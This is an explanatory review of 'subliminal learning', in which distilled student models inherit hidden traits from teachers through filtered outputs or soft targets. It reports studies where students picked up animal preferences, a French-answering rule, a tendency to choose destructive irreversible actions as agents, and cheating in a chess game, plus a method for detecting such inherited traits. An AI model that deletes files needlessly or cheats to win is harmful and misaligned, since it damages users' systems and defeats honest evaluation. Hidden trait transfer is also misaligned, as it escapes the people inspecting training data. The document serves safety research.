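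Researchers disagree on whether a student must share the teacher's starting weights to pick up its bias. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it must, because the teacher acts much like a random network when it turns a bias into slight changes in its numbers, and only a student with the same structure can recover the bias from those changes. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found counterexamples in small language models. They varied the initial random weights and the order of the training texts, then counted the students whose preference for the target animal exceeded that of every control student.

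| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Text order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Some transfer thus occurs without shared weights, but it is usually tiny. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast between model families. After training on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favoured cats, a Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student did so in only a few per cent, up from none in 1,000.

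### What soft targets add

In most of these experiments, the student trained on text its teacher wrote, which amounts to hard targets. Soft targets often transmit more, and Tang and colleagues found that transfer with them was more consistent and needed less training. In their soft-target experiments, the student wrote ordinary text and the teacher supplied the probabilities. The text never mentioned the target animal, but words related to it appeared among the biased teacher's ten most likely next tokens over a hundred times as often as among the original model's. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, transfer dropped sharply, though not to zero. Much of the transfer therefore came from the probabilities of tokens that were not chosen, which a person checking the text would not see.

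Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried to pass on more complex traits, including the ability to predict the outputs of a small random network, which cannot be learned from existing text. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 38% for a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text and none for one trained on the sampled tokens. The filter had also removed digits and task-related words from the probabilities, so the first student could not learn the trait directly from the rejected tokens. Another teacher followed an arbitrary rule about when to answer in French. Students learned this rule from both kinds of target, but the one trained on sampled tokens needed a dataset 50 times larger. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also describes the full distribution as a richer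 channel for unwanted behaviour.

A trait can even pass through a single score for each answer. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student wrote numbers or invented syllables, and a judge with a favourite animal scored them. The student's preference moved measurably towards the judge's in 17 of the 48 settings. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by about 7%. When the judge came from another model family, Kim and Choi detected no transfer.

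### Agents that inherit a tendency to act

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied agents' actions rather than stated preferences such as favourite animals. They trained a teacher to prefer irreversible actions, such as deleting a file, where reversible ones would also work. They then trained a student from the same base model on records of the teacher doing harmless tasks, after filtering out every record with a recognisably destructive action. A control student learned from a teacher trained on the same tasks with reversible actions instead.

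| Measure | Original model | Control student | Student of the biased teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive choice in a single decision | 1.2% | 6.9% | 35.5% |
| Destructive first choice over several turns | 3.2% | 4.9% | 24.9% |
| Something destroyed by the end of several turns | 6.4% | 11.2% | 33.9% |

The tendency persisted in the tests with several turns, where the agent could investigate before it acted and its actions affected the simulated environment. Its strength varied greatly between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% in the single-decision test. With a student from another model family, the average rose from 16.2% to 25.5%, but one of the three runs fell well below the original model.

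Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted the destructive tendency. The biased teacher's filtered records showed more cautious choices than the control teacher's, so imitating the visible actions should have made the student safer. The filter may have left a trace in the remaining records, since it removed over half of the biased teacher's records on average and almost none of the control teacher's. But with larger models, the filter kept most of the records and the students still became more destructive. A teacher that was destructive only after a particular phrase didn't pass on this rule, possibly because it had learned the rule weakly.

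### Students with fresh weights

Policy distillation usually trains a new, often smaller network from random weights. The one-step theorem doesn't apply to such a student, and in the digit experiment the effect fell to chance when the student and teacher started from different weights. There is therefore little reason to expect that the Atari students acquired teacher preferences that weren't reflected in the targets.

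Students may also pick up little of a teacher's other behavior from ordinary outputs on ordinary inputs, even when both networks start from the same weights. Zhang and Chen trained networks to classify both digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student began as a copy of the teacher from before this change and learned to match only the teacher's digit outputs on real digits. In a very narrow network, the student confused the clothes about 41% as often as its teacher. The effect shrank in wider networks and practically disappeared in convolutional ones, the type that DQN uses for screen images. Game-playing students may pick up slightly more, because a policy uses the same outputs in every state, whereas digits and clothing had separate outputs.

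With language models, by contrast, developers often train the teacher and student from the same base model, as Yang and colleagues did. Subliminal learning is strongest under these conditions, and the soft targets that make such distillation efficient may also make it transmit unintended traits more effectively.

A developer who suspects an inherited trait may not know what to test for. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) train copies of the student on several tasks from the same teacher and look for the weight change that the copies share. The skills needed vary from task to task, but a general trait should change the weights in a similar way each time. Amplifying the shared change made the student mention the teacher's favourite animal in unrelated answers. The method can miss a trait that only some of the tasks transmit.

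An experimenter could use the fork game to test directly whether starting weights matter when a policy is distilled. They would train a teacher to prefer gold and distil it only in mazes without coins, once into a network with the teacher's initial weights and once into a network with fresh ones. If the first student then favoured gold at the fork and the second didn't, the preference would have passed to the first student through targets that never showed it.

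### Is the inherited thing a goal?

The agents of Dang and colleagues provide some support for calling the tendency a goal. It appeared in tasks they had not trained on, after several steps of investigation, and it changed how the episodes ended. Dubiński and colleagues found something similar in a chess environment where an agent can win only by cheating. Students trained only on numbers from a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Cheating there takes several coordinated steps, so a bias towards a single word can't explain it. Someone who assumed that these students had a goal would have predicted their behaviour better than someone who looked only at their training data.

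Other results can be explained without assuming that the student pursues outcomes. Blank and colleagues propose that a student learns a constant shift in its internal activity, which could make some words and actions more likely without any representation of what they lead to. The student also learned the rule about answering in French, which serves no outcome. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that only about half of the answers from their animal-loving Qwen students were valid, compared with 99% before training, so the training had disrupted how the model answered as well as changing its favourite animal. When the task explicitly forbade destruction, the destructive agents chose it 0% to 3% of the time in nearly every condition. This looks more like a default choice than an outcome they work towards, although an agent can have a goal and still give it up when told to.

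"Disposition" is a safer word than "goal" until experimenters separate the action from its result. With the destructive agents, they could make deletion reversible and tell the agent so. An agent that pursues destruction should then use the delete command less, while one that has only inherited a habit of choosing "delete" should keep using it. They could also remove the command but leave a longer way to destroy the same file, which only an agent that pursues destruction should take.
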